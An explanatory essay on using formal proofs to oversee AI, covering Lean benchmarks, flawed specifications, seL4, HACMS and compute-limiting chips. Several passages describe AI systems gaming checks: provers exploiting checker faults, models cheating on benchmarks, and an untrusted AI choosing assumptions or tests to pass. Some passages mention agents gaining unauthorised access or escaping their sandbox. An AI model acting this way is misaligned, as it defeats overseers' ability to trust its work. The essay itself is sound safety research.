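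Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford, cares more about oversight. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, expects AI systems to produce arguments too long and too clever for experts to review. A person could check a short statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and leave checking its enormous proof to Lean. Christian Szegedy, chief scientist at the start-up Morph Labs, wants to extend this to AI reasoning more widely. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) describes his plan to have AI translate informal arguments, which are prone to errors and subversion, into logic that a machine can check.

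### From a request to a checked program

VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, contains about 1,000 programming problems in the language Rust. One is to write a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit whole number and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. For example, 123 becomes 321, and −120 becomes −21. The input 1,999,999,999 gives 0, because its reverse, 9,999,999,991, is larger than the largest 32-bit number, 2,147,483,647.

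Here is one way to write the request in Lean.

```
def revNat (n : Nat) : Nat := Nat.ofDigits 10 (Nat.digits 10 n).reverse
def revSpec (x : Int) : Int :=
  let r := x.sign * revNat x.natAbs
  if -2^31 ≤ r ∧ r < 2^31 then r else 0
```

Mathlib's `digits` lists the digits of 123 from last to first, as [3, 2, 1]. Reversing the list gives [1, 2, 3], which `ofDigits` turns into 1 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 100 = 321. The rest of the code restores the minus sign and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The theorem to prove is that, for every 32-bit *x*, the program finishes without an error and returns `revSpec x`.

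*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Asymptotic, a start-up that sells verification, worked through this problem with its own version of the specification. The benchmark's program repeatedly takes the last digit off one number and adds it to the end of another. For 123, the pairs are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). A translator turned the Rust program into Lean, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proof. Most of the proof shows that continuing from any of these pairs leads to the specified answer. Claude wrote the proof in about two minutes. It was about 150 lines long, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The check would have worked the same way if an untrusted AI had also written the program.

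**Approving the specification is the step that still needs human judgement.** If a program that reverses numbers returns 0 when it fails, a user who gets 0 can't always tell a failure from an answer, because 0 is also the correct reversal of 0. A bank might prefer an error message. Lean can't show which behaviour is better, because a program that returns 0 and one that reports an error can each meet its own specification.

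The reviewer also has to understand the specification. Asymptotic's specification builds the reversed number one digit at a time, much as the program does, and in the abridged listings it is longer than the program. Someone who would miss a mistake in the code might well miss the same mistake in the specification. *CLEVER* (2025), a Lean benchmark, avoids specifications that a computer can run, because they tend to reveal the implementation. A sorting function is a better case for oversight, since even a very complicated sorting program can have a two-line specification.

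Asymptotic's version even appears to contain a mistake. It treats 2,147,483,648 as too large when the number is negative, although −2,147,483,648 fits in 32 bits. This is harmless, because only −8,463,847,412 would reverse to −2,147,483,648, and it isn't a 32-bit input. A careful reviewer could work this out, or use a theorem prover to show that Asymptotic's specification and `revSpec` agree on every input.

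Either specification fixes the answer for every input, so a hostile AI that wrote the program could affect only how the program computes the answer, for example by making it slow. If the specification had required only that the program never crash, the AI could have made it return any numbers.

### Proving given specifications

Benchmarks differ in how much the AI has to write. *P³* (2026) compares several: some require only a proof, others require a program and a proof, and CLEVER and VERINA also require the specification. VeriContest scores each task separately. When VeriContest came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest scores with one attempt per problem: 92% for writing programs, 48% for writing specifications, 14% for proving given programs correct, and 5% for doing all three.

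By October, proving was no longer the hard part. Serbanuta and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from VeriContest's problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. This result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's score, because Claude could revise each proof in response to Lean's error messages. They later proved all the theorems again for about a third of the cost by trying a cheaper model first. By Shah's standard, under which a tool matters if it makes safety cheap, these results are very encouraging for small programs that already have a specification.

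In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a system they built at AWS around Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *AlgoVeri* (2026), in the table below, covers classical algorithms, and NTP4VC comes from industrial verification projects.

| Benchmark | Tasks | An earlier score | AWS system, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
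| VERINA | 189 | 4.9% (2025) | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 62.3% (2026) | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 54.0% (2026) | 79.0% of the 143 tasks that worked in a newer version of Lean |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 3.0% (2026) | 99.5% |
| AEGIS | 2,000 | None | 52.7% |

The AWS scores on the first four benchmarks include refutations, which are proofs that a program does not meet its specification. Refutations can be as useful as proofs of correctness. On VERINA, an earlier system, Aristotle, proved 160 programs correct and refuted another 23, so about one in eight of the supplied programs didn't match their specifications.

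Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS because the older benchmarks had become too easy. An AI writes a program in Rust, a translator converts it to Lean, and another AI writes statements about it. The proofs must handle details such as arithmetic overflow. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 84% of statements about edge cases but only 31% of explicit contracts, which state what a program requires and guarantees. It left 943 statements unresolved, some of which may be false.

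Most of these tasks involve a single function, whereas real software can have millions of lines. Galois is developing a benchmark based on deployable industrial systems instead of toy problems, with a private set of problems so that developers can't train on the answers. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

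### Proofs of flawed specifications

Measuring how well AI writes specifications is harder, because someone has to decide which ones are right. VeriContest runs each specification on examples that it should accept and on altered examples that it should reject. CLEVER is stricter. It requires a proof that the AI's specification is equivalent to one written by a person, so a correct specification fails if the person made a mistake.

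In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER with three AI agents and found that 80 of its 161 human-written specifications were flawed. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

In 21 problems, the author misunderstood the request, and in 48, the author made a mistake writing it in Lean. The most common Lean mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". Suppose the waterworks wants a rule that, for every hour, if it is night then the dose is low. With this mistake, the rule would require every hour to be at night and have a low dose, which no program can satisfy. Another 12 problems had the equivalent of missing brackets. Lean reads "A or B and C" as "A or (B and C)", so if the author meant "(A or B) and C", a program that satisfies A no longer has to satisfy C.

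The agents nevertheless produced programs, with proofs that Lean accepted, for many of the flawed specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 34 of them, GPT-5.4 for 33, and the open model Kimi K2.5 for 24. In each case, Lean correctly verified that the program met the specification, but the specification was wrong. Some of these programs may still do what the original request asked, but the proofs don't establish that.

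When the agents only had to write a program and prove it correct, they reported about half of the flawed specifications. They found most of the others when they wrote their own specification from the request and tried to prove it equivalent to CLEVER's. Comparing specifications this way is a promising way to catch mistakes, especially with models from different companies. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together identified 77 of the 81 entries with a flawed specification or supporting definition, although the audit's verdicts on those entries came from Claude's work.

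But two specifications can differ without either being wrong. For 13 of CLEVER's problems, the request allowed more than one reasonable reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the human-written one. A person then has to choose between the readings. The equivalence test also has a loophole. If no program can satisfy either specification, Lean accepts a proof that they are equivalent, since the same programs (none) satisfy both.

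Claude succeeded on 159 of the 161 problems over several attempts if we count every specification that the agents considered a reasonable reading, and on 67 if we count only those it proved equivalent to the human-written specification. The first number depends heavily on the AI's own judgement, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. The second counts correct specifications as failures when the human-written ones contain mistakes. It isn't clear how good current models are at writing specifications, but they seem to be a lot better than CLEVER's official scores suggest.

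Another benchmark has the same problem as CLEVER. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and asked AI for programs and proofs. In September 2025, 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one of nine models. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successes and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were badly translated. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses only three of the benchmark's nine Lean collections because of problems with the specifications in the other six.

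### Other ways an accepted proof can mislead

An AI can make a theorem easier to prove by adding an axiom. If the axiom is false, the proof may establish nothing, and even a true axiom might assume what someone wanted to check. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so the usual remedy is to reject any proof that uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Ganguly and colleagues also freeze the theorem statement, so that the AI can change only the proof, and they ignore the AI's own reports of success. In AEGIS, a separate agent writes the statements so that the prover can't choose easier ones.

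None of this helps if a definition doesn't mean what its name suggests. One task in the vericoding benchmark is to write a function that adds two numbers given as strings of 0s and 1s. The definition that converts strings to numbers puts the smallest digit first, so 110 means 3, although most people would read it as 6. This is a good convention, but someone who doesn't notice it might ask the verified function to add 01 and 01, expecting 1 + 1. The function treats each string as 2 and can correctly return 001, which means 4 under the definition but looks like 1 to the user.

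Running the definition on a few examples would expose this immediately. Serbanuta and colleagues tested their specifications on VeriContest's correct and altered examples, and the tests were conclusive for 658 of the 1,007 problems. AI agents reviewed some or all of the specifications in each remaining group and found no mistakes. A person should probably read the important definitions as well. It also helps if people write the main statement themselves, because their mistakes will be accidental, whereas an AI might benefit from a particular mistake.

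A proof about a translated program applies to the original only if the translation is accurate. An AI asked to verify complicated code might simplify it first and leave out the part with the bug. A mechanical translator is safer, and engineers can check its output by running both versions on the same inputs. Serbanuta and colleagues did this on 19,555 test cases and found no differences, but the cases came from only 105 of the 1,007 programs, and tests could miss differences even in those. They also had to rewrite some of the code or specifications for 27 problems before their tools could handle them. Writing the program in Lean from the start avoids the translation, but people must still trust the compiler.

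Finally, the checker can have faults. The kernel may contain bugs, and Lean also lets a file define new notation and run code while Lean processes it, so what a reviewer sees may not be what the kernel checks. Mathematicians rarely run into such faults by accident, but a prover that developers reward for accepted proofs could learn to exploit them. In their experiments, Bursuc and colleagues noticed models cheating in several ways and wrote a script to reject those cheats.

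Users can reduce this risk by keeping the trusted statement in a separate file, running a fixed copy of Lean that the AI can't alter, and rechecking the proof with an independently written kernel. People can also search for faults before an AI finds them. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* describes evenings spent feeding Lean unusual inputs to try to make it accept a false statement. Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for using formal methods to audit AI.

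A proof is still useful when some of these problems remain, because it limits where a bug can be. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* points out that if a program is proved to meet its specification, an attacker can't exploit a mismatch between the two. The attacker has to find a mistake in how the specification describes the world, or a side channel, which is a leak through something the specification leaves out, such as the program's running time.

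### Which work has a specification to check

Sorting suits this kind of oversight because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. If an AI translates an old program into a safer language, the old program can serve as the specification, and the new one must give the same output for every input. In principle, an AI company could use the same approach when its models write faster versions of its training code.

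Training code mostly uses rounded decimal numbers, though, and adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. The specification would have to define how much difference is acceptable. The tools also need to improve. Serbanuta and colleagues had to replace a square root in one program because their tools couldn't represent that kind of number.

People can formally specify only parts of other safety work. Suppose an AI writes a program that monitors other AI systems. Engineers could prove that the program records every action those systems take, but they couldn't prove that it flags every deceptive action without a formal definition of deception. They would have to rely on tests and human judgement to assess how well it detects deception, which is the most important part.

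Research proposals are even harder to check. Suppose an untrusted AI suggests testing the maze robot in 500 random mazes with the green signs moved, and concludes that a robot that reaches every exit has learned the right goal. A proof checker could confirm that if the mazes are independent and the robot never fails, its failure rate in mazes of this kind is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But the robot might be following some other cue that happens to mark the exit in all 500 mazes. An AI trying to get the robot to pass could deliberately propose a test that wouldn't reveal this, even if every formal statement in its proposal were true.

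With a policy recommendation, the disagreement is usually about the assumptions. Suppose an AI recommends that governments inspect all large data centres, and proves the following argument in Lean:

1. Training a dangerous AI takes at least a certain amount of computing power.
2. Inspectors will notice anyone who uses that much.
3. So nobody can train a dangerous AI unnoticed.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, so the kernel accepts the proof. A critic would reply that a better algorithm might need a tenth of the computing power, or that a government might hide a data centre. Writing the argument formally is still useful because it shows the critic exactly which assumptions to dispute. But it provides little protection against an AI that can choose its own assumptions, since the proof gives no evidence that they are true.

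Miranda is more optimistic about how much people can formalise, and sees no reason in principle why mathematics couldn't express values and relationships, including love. Even if that is right, somebody would have to decide whether the mathematics matched what they meant, and Miranda accepts that this may always be a job for people. For a policy, this could be harder than judging the recommendation in ordinary language. Dodds (2025), who is enthusiastic about making proofs easier to produce, thinks that most real systems are hard to specify, and titled a blog post on the subject "Specifications Don't Exist".

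*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* agrees that writing specifications is the main obstacle and expresses hope for better tools. A commenter replied that better tools would only move the problem, because no formal system can check from the inside whether its specification matches the world, and the author accepted this. Tools could still help by showing people examples of what a specification allows, as with the strings of 0s and 1s, but the examples only help people who already know what they want.

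For now, proofs that are easy to produce will probably speed up programming and mathematics more than they speed up decisions about which safety research to trust. Another commenter worried that the research programme could make misaligned AI better at programming. Ganguly and colleagues suggest rewarding models for accepted proofs during training, which could have that effect. The post's author shared the worry but expected AI to become superhuman at software engineering within two years anyway, and preferred to work on formal methods so that people would have some chance of controlling it.

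## Verified software and hardware

Proving something about an operating system doesn't require a definition of alignment, but it could still affect who controls dangerous AI, because AI models run on ordinary computers. A thief who breaks into a company's servers can copy a model without building one. An AI agent that finds a flaw in the software around it might escape its developers' control. Governments that agreed to slow AI development would need a way to know whether each other's computers were being used in line with the agreement.

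### What engineers proved about seL4

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof from 2009. This kind of kernel, which is unrelated to Lean's, is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The kernel can change anything in memory, so there is no limit to the damage a fault in it can do. seL4 contains only the code that needs this power. Device drivers and everything else run outside it as ordinary programs, which keeps the kernel down to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

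Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe a proof that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. Let *s* be a state of the C program, σ a state in the specification, and R(σ, *s*) the statement that the two match. They proved that

if R(σ, *s*) and the code can go from *s* to *s*′, then the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, *s*′).

If the two match when the kernel starts running, they therefore match after every step.

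For example, the kernel must choose which program runs next. The specification lets it choose any program that is ready, or leave the processor idle. The C code chooses a ready program with the highest priority, which the specification permits. If it could choose a program that was still waiting for data, the proof would fail. A kernel that always left the processor idle would also satisfy this part of the specification, much as an empty list satisfies an incomplete specification for sorting. Klein and colleagues rule this out with a second, more detailed specification that includes the priorities.

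The theorem also covers malicious programs, because the model allows programs to do anything with the memory they control. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or make it run an attacker's code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) describes later proofs that a program can't change data unless the system's access policy allows it.

While proving that the C code matched the detailed specification, Klein and colleagues found 160 bugs, many serious enough to crash the kernel or let an attacker in. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of these.

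### What the proof assumes and what it cost

Klein and colleagues don't claim that seL4 is secure for every purpose. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

- The hardware might be faulty, or somebody might have tampered with it.
- There might be mistakes in the remaining assembly code, or in the 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- A device that writes directly to memory, without going through the processor, might overwrite the kernel.
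- An attacker might work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

Devices that write directly to memory are a particular concern for AI because GPUs do this. A company that ran a model on top of seL4 would also have to verify the GPU's driver or add hardware that restricts which memory the GPU can reach.

The proof took about 20 person-years. Eleven went into seL4 itself and nine into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and programming. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six person-years.

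The proof covers 7,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years. At that rate, an operating system with ten million lines would take roughly 15,000 person-years to verify. The work would probably grow faster than the code, because a change in one place can break a property that the proof relies on elsewhere. Klein and colleagues once changed less than 5% of the code and needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

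### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to test whether verified software could withstand real attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking several vehicles, with full access to their source code. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator. They could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

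Researchers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, and the hackers returned at the end of each phase. In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They also proved that the software would discard any message without valid credentials. The hackers had six weeks and all the source code, but couldn't break in.

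In the harder second phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide one of the onboard computers into two parts, with the essential code in one and an ordinary Linux system running camera software in the other. They gave the hackers full control of the Linux part. The hackers destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't get into the other part or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter survived similar attacks in the air, from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. The safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls.

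This is encouraging for anyone who wants to contain an AI agent, since the hackers were in the position of an AI that had taken over its virtual machine. But the camera software needed only a narrow connection to the rest of the aircraft. A useful AI agent may need to send email, install programs and browse the internet, and it could do harm through any of these channels without breaking out of its virtual machine.

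The trials also don't show how much of the improvement came from proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the researchers both redesigned it and verified parts of it. Adding passwords and separating the components, without proving anything, might have stopped some of the same attacks. Most of the helicopter's software remained unverified, and people had to argue informally from the theorems about seL4 to the safety of the whole aircraft. The rules excluded radio jamming and physical attacks.

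DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry have since adopted the tools. Adoption has been slow, though. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* describes plans to try such software on Reaper drones, 13 years after HACMS began.

### AI attackers and AI provers

AI has made the problem more urgent. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

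Ammann cites these cases in a £20 million call for proposals, which the Safeguarded AI programme published in May 2026 after its turn to cybersecurity. The call argues that AI could end up helping defenders more than attackers:

1. Someone attacking over a network can only send data.
2. The attack works if some input makes a program do something its designers didn't intend.
3. If the designers specify what the program may do, and prove that it does nothing else, there is no such input to find.
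4. Proofs of this kind used to be too expensive, but AI is making them cheap.

The third step seems right as long as the specification and the assumptions are right. Fisher and colleagues describe some good evidence for this from a test of C compilers, in which researchers fed the compilers randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the description of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no errors in its verified core of the kind they had found in every other compiler.

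Even perfect proofs would leave many attacks possible. The call excludes phishing, compromised suppliers, badly configured systems and physical side channels, and estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. Suppose, though this is only a guess, that software flaws made up a similar share of a 10% risk that someone steals a particular AI model. Removing every flaw would then reduce the risk to about 6.5%. The reduction would be smaller if the thieves switched to bribing an employee.

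Verified software can still be configured wrongly. One of the call's suggested projects would verify the software that decides which computers on a private network may connect to each other. The theorem would be that only authorised devices can connect, and only to the machines that the network's policy permits. If an administrator forgets to remove a former contractor's laptop from the list of authorised devices, the software will still let the laptop in, and the theorem will still hold.

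In their own accounts of how their agents gained unauthorised access in 2026, AI companies mention both wrongly configured test environments and software weaknesses. Proofs could remove some of the software weaknesses, but they mostly wouldn't stop somebody from connecting a test to the real internet by mistake.

It is too early to say how much AI lowers the cost of verifying a large system, because Serbanuta and colleagues obtained their cheap proofs for small programs. The funding call should give better evidence. Each team has six weeks to build and verify a component. A separate team of attackers, who watch the work throughout, then has a week to break it. The builders spend another week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The cycle repeats until November 2027.

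A team of four working for six weeks does about half a person-year of work. If it verified something as difficult as seL4, it would have used about a twentieth of the original 11 person-years of labour, plus perhaps £200,000 of computing. By October 2026 Ammann was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, but the programme hadn't yet published results. Ammann was still accepting proposals in November.

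A simpler alternative to proof is to use an AI model to find flaws in a program and then fix them, as happened with Firefox. This works on existing software without a specification, though it never shows that no flaws remain. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code, because it is much easier to design a program and its proof together. For most software, finding and fixing flaws is therefore likely to help sooner. Proofs make more sense for small components that protect many others, such as the kernel an AI agent runs on or the program that guards a model's weights.

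### Chips that enforce an agreement

Better security makes a model harder to steal, but it doesn't slow down the company that built it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provably compliant hardware", chips that would restrict developers too by running only programs that come with suitable proofs. Hardware-enabled guarantees are a more modest proposal. A chip would enforce a few simple rules, such as a limit on how much computing it does, without requiring any proofs about the AI running on it.

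Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without permission. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take over 3,000 years to reach the limit, but 10,000 of them would take less than four months. The limit therefore has to apply to a company's chips as a group. Inspectors could enforce it by issuing each chip a licence with a digitally signed budget of *g* operations. The chip would count the operations it had used, *u*, and reject any job of *c* operations that would take it over the budget. This rule and the proof that it keeps the chip within its budget are short in Lean.

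```
def run (g u c : Nat) : Nat := if u + c ≤ g then u + c else u
theorem within (g u c : Nat) (h : u ≤ g) : run g u c ≤ g := by
  unfold run; split <;> assumption
```

The theorem is that a chip within its budget stays within it after any request. If a company's licences add up to less than 10²⁶ operations, its licensed chips can't complete a forbidden training run, however the company connects them.

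Even this theorem has a specification gap. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but a 64-bit counter in a chip can only count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, it would reach that limit in about five hours and start again from zero. Engineers would need a longer counter, and they would probably notice this if they tried to prove the theorem about the circuit itself.

The rule is also crude because it counts the operations used to answer users' questions, so a popular chatbot could use up its company's licences in a few months. Inspectors could instead limit how fast large groups of chips exchange data, since training usually needs faster connections between more chips than answering questions does. But this would work less well if developers found better ways to train over slow connections.

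Engineers could prove that the counter works, that the chip loads only approved control software, and that it rejects forged licences if the signature scheme is secure. Ammann's call proposes extending proofs down to circuit designs, but much of the groundwork is missing. For many processors, the only description of what each instruction does is a manual hundreds of pages long, and its ambiguities emerge when two manufacturers interpret it differently.

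As with the DNA synthesiser, a theorem about the design might not apply to the actual machine. The owner of a chip could open its casing and cut the wire to the counter. HACMS excluded physical attacks, and the seL4 proofs assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. Ignoring physical attacks by the owner makes sense for a helicopter, because its owner wants it to be secure, but under an agreement to slow AI, the chip's owner might be the attacker.

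Manufacturers could make this harder with casings that show if they have been opened and sensors that erase the chip's secret keys. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a company had altered 1% of its 10,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. But the inspectors would have to recognise the alteration, and the sample wouldn't cover any data centre they didn't know about.

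The remaining problems are political. Governments would have to agree on the limit, who issues licences, and what to do about chips that companies have already bought. A country with its own chip factories could refuse to take part. Proofs might make negotiations easier if a government worries that the control software would let a rival switch off its data centres. If the software were public and came with a proof that only jointly signed licences could affect a chip, the government's own experts could check the proof. Ammann also wants certificates that outsiders can check without learning any secrets, which might let a company show that it had obeyed the limit without revealing its model.

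Verified chips could therefore be a useful part of what Critch calls a pivotal process. AI provers could help by making it cheaper to verify a whole chip. However, the theorem about the budget is easy enough for a student to prove, and the agreement and the inspections would still be the hard part.

### Verified tools and general AI

Some people hope to avoid the dangers of general AI by using AI only to produce verified programs. Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used library for testing software on random inputs, likes verified programs but thinks they can't replace work on the safety of general AI. His *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that people wouldn't give up machine learning for verified programs, because ordinary code won't match machine learning at what it does best. For instance, nobody has written a conventional program that can hold a conversation nearly as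 well as a language model.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to have AI rewrite a network's knowledge as code may work for some skills, but there is little reason to expect it to work for all. A better approach is to surround the network with verified software, as seL4 surrounded Linux on the quadcopter. Hatfield-Dodds could accept this as part of a portfolio, but someone would still have to address any harm the network could do through its permitted channels.

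He also objects to tool AI, which answers questions or produces things on request but doesn't act by itself. He argues that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer, and asking again. This takes two lines of Python, given functions that connect to a camera and a robot.

```
while True:
    robot(tool("What command should the robot run next?", camera()))
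```

The objection doesn't apply to a verified sorting function, which only sorts lists even when run in a loop, but it does apply to a general language model and perhaps even to a theorem prover. Someone with a formal model of the robot's surroundings could ask the prover for a proof that some sequence of commands gets the robot through a locked door. If the proof constructs the sequence, the robot can follow it.

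Verified software could limit what such a loop can do, but only on computers whose owners install it, and someone who wants an unrestricted agent won't. A chip that counts operations couldn't prevent unrestricted agents either, because the same calculation might be used to answer a question or control a robot. Verification is more useful to an owner who wants to limit an agent. At the waterworks, a careful operator could run the loop through the gatekeeper so that the AI could order only acceptable doses of chlorine, but a careless one could connect the loop directly to the pump.

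## Machine-made proofs in alignment theory

Theorem provers might also help less directly, by speeding up mathematical alignment research. For example, some mathematicians study how one AI could trust another. Their results could change how developers build AI systems, even though the work isn't meant to verify any particular system.

Bob, the sceptic in Arbital's dialogue about a proof-only machine, says that if MIRI had always had a perfect prover, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by only a week or a month. He says its researchers almost never had an exact statement they needed to prove, except for perhaps seven days at a time.

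Suppose a group works for ten years and spends a fraction *p* of that time trying to prove statements it has already settled on. A perfect prover would save the group 10*p* years if it changed nothing else. Bob's figure of one month implies that *p* is about 0.8%. If *p* were 20%, the prover would save two years. MIRI's results give some idea of which value of *p* is closer to the truth.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

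A formal system such as ZF can make statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and the system can represent strings as numbers. Let □*x* be the statement, inside the system, that *x* has a proof. The notation ⊢ *x* means that the system really does prove *x*. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that

if ⊢ □*x* → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

The forum post *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) translates the symbols into ordinary words. It calls □*x* "belief" and □*x* → *x* "reliability", meaning that if the system believes *x*, then *x* is true. "Trust" is the system's belief that it is reliable, □(□*x* → *x*). In these terms, a system that trusts itself about *x* must believe *x*.

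Take *x* to be the false statement 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "I will never prove 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931.

The theorem creates a problem for an AI that wants to hand its work to a successor. Suppose the AI at the waterworks orders a dose of chlorine only after proving in ZF that the dose is safe. Suppose it also considers building a faster AI that follows the same rule.

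1. The successor will order a dose *d* only if ZF proves Safe(*d*).
2. Before building it, the original AI wants a proof that the successor will order only safe doses.
3. The obvious way to get one is to prove in ZF that, for every *d*, □Safe(*d*) → Safe(*d*).
4. But then, by Löb's theorem, ZF proves Safe(*d*) for every *d*, including a dose that poisons the town.

If ZF proves only true statements, the AI can't complete step 3. It could check every dose in advance, but then it wouldn't need a successor. Or it could reason in a stronger system with an extra axiom that ZF is right about doses. It could then approve a successor that used ZF, but that successor couldn't approve a copy of itself, so each generation would need a weaker system than the last.

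Researchers at MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle and spent years looking for ways around it. The small program that installs new controllers at the waterworks avoids this obstacle if engineers can show by arithmetic that each version stays within the limits. The obstacle applies again if a new version chooses its doses by searching for proofs in the same system.

A theorem prover would hardly have helped anyone find the Löbian obstacle, because Löb had proved his theorem decades earlier and the rest of the argument takes only a few lines. Researchers had to notice that an old result in logic matters to an AI that builds other AIs, and then decide what kind of trust to ask for instead.

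### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma, named after the alignment researcher James Payor, is an even better example for Bob. Andrew Critch published it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* and explained it in words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a certain group cooperates. The lemma is that

if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

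Critch reads □*x* → *x* as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. On this reading, the assumption is that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy, and the conclusion is that it cooperates.

The proof needs two rules about □. If the system proves *a*, it also proves □*a*. And if it proves *a* → *b*, it also proves □*a* → □*b*.

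1. ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*). This is true whatever *x* means, because if *x* holds, then "if □*x*, then *x*" holds too.
2. ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), by applying the rule for implications to step 1.
3. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □*x* → *x*, by joining steps 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*), because the system can prove that it has proved step 4.
6. ⊢ *x*, from steps 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

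Here is the same argument in Lean.

```
theorem payor {F : Type} (imp : F → F → F) (box : F → F) (Pr : F → Prop)
    (weaken : ∀ a b, Pr (imp a (imp b a)))
    (detach : ∀ {a b}, Pr (imp a b) → Pr a → Pr b)
    (chain : ∀ {a b c}, Pr (imp a b) → Pr (imp b c) → Pr (imp a c))
    (nec : ∀ {a}, Pr a → Pr (box a))
    (mono : ∀ {a b}, Pr (imp a b) → Pr (imp (box a) (box b)))
    (x : F) (h : Pr (imp (box (imp (box x) x)) x)) : Pr x :=
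  have trust := chain (mono (weaken x (box x))) h
  detach h (nec trust)
```

`F` is the type of statements, `Pr a` means ⊢ *a*, and the assumptions from `weaken` to `mono` are the system's rules. The statement is seven lines long and the proof is two.

Critch estimates that proving cooperation this way takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with 18 for a proof that starts by establishing Löb's theorem. Both proofs use the same rules about □, so logicians could have proved the lemma in the 1950s, and a modern prover would presumably find the proof at once. The hard part was thinking of the statement, which originally assumed an equivalence until Critch noticed that one direction was enough.

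Real agents are rarely certain of anything, so a probabilistic version of Payor's Lemma would be more useful. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proves one, but its author hadn't yet confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable. Even if a perfect prover had supplied the proof, the author would still have had that doubt.

### Theorems that were hard to prove

MIRI's work on logical induction supports Bob less well. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before knowing whether they are true, such as a 10% chance that some distant digit of π is 7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell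 the share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it.

Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing both a statement and its negation at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20, pay out $1 on whichever turns out to be true, and keep 20 cents. The trader could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake.

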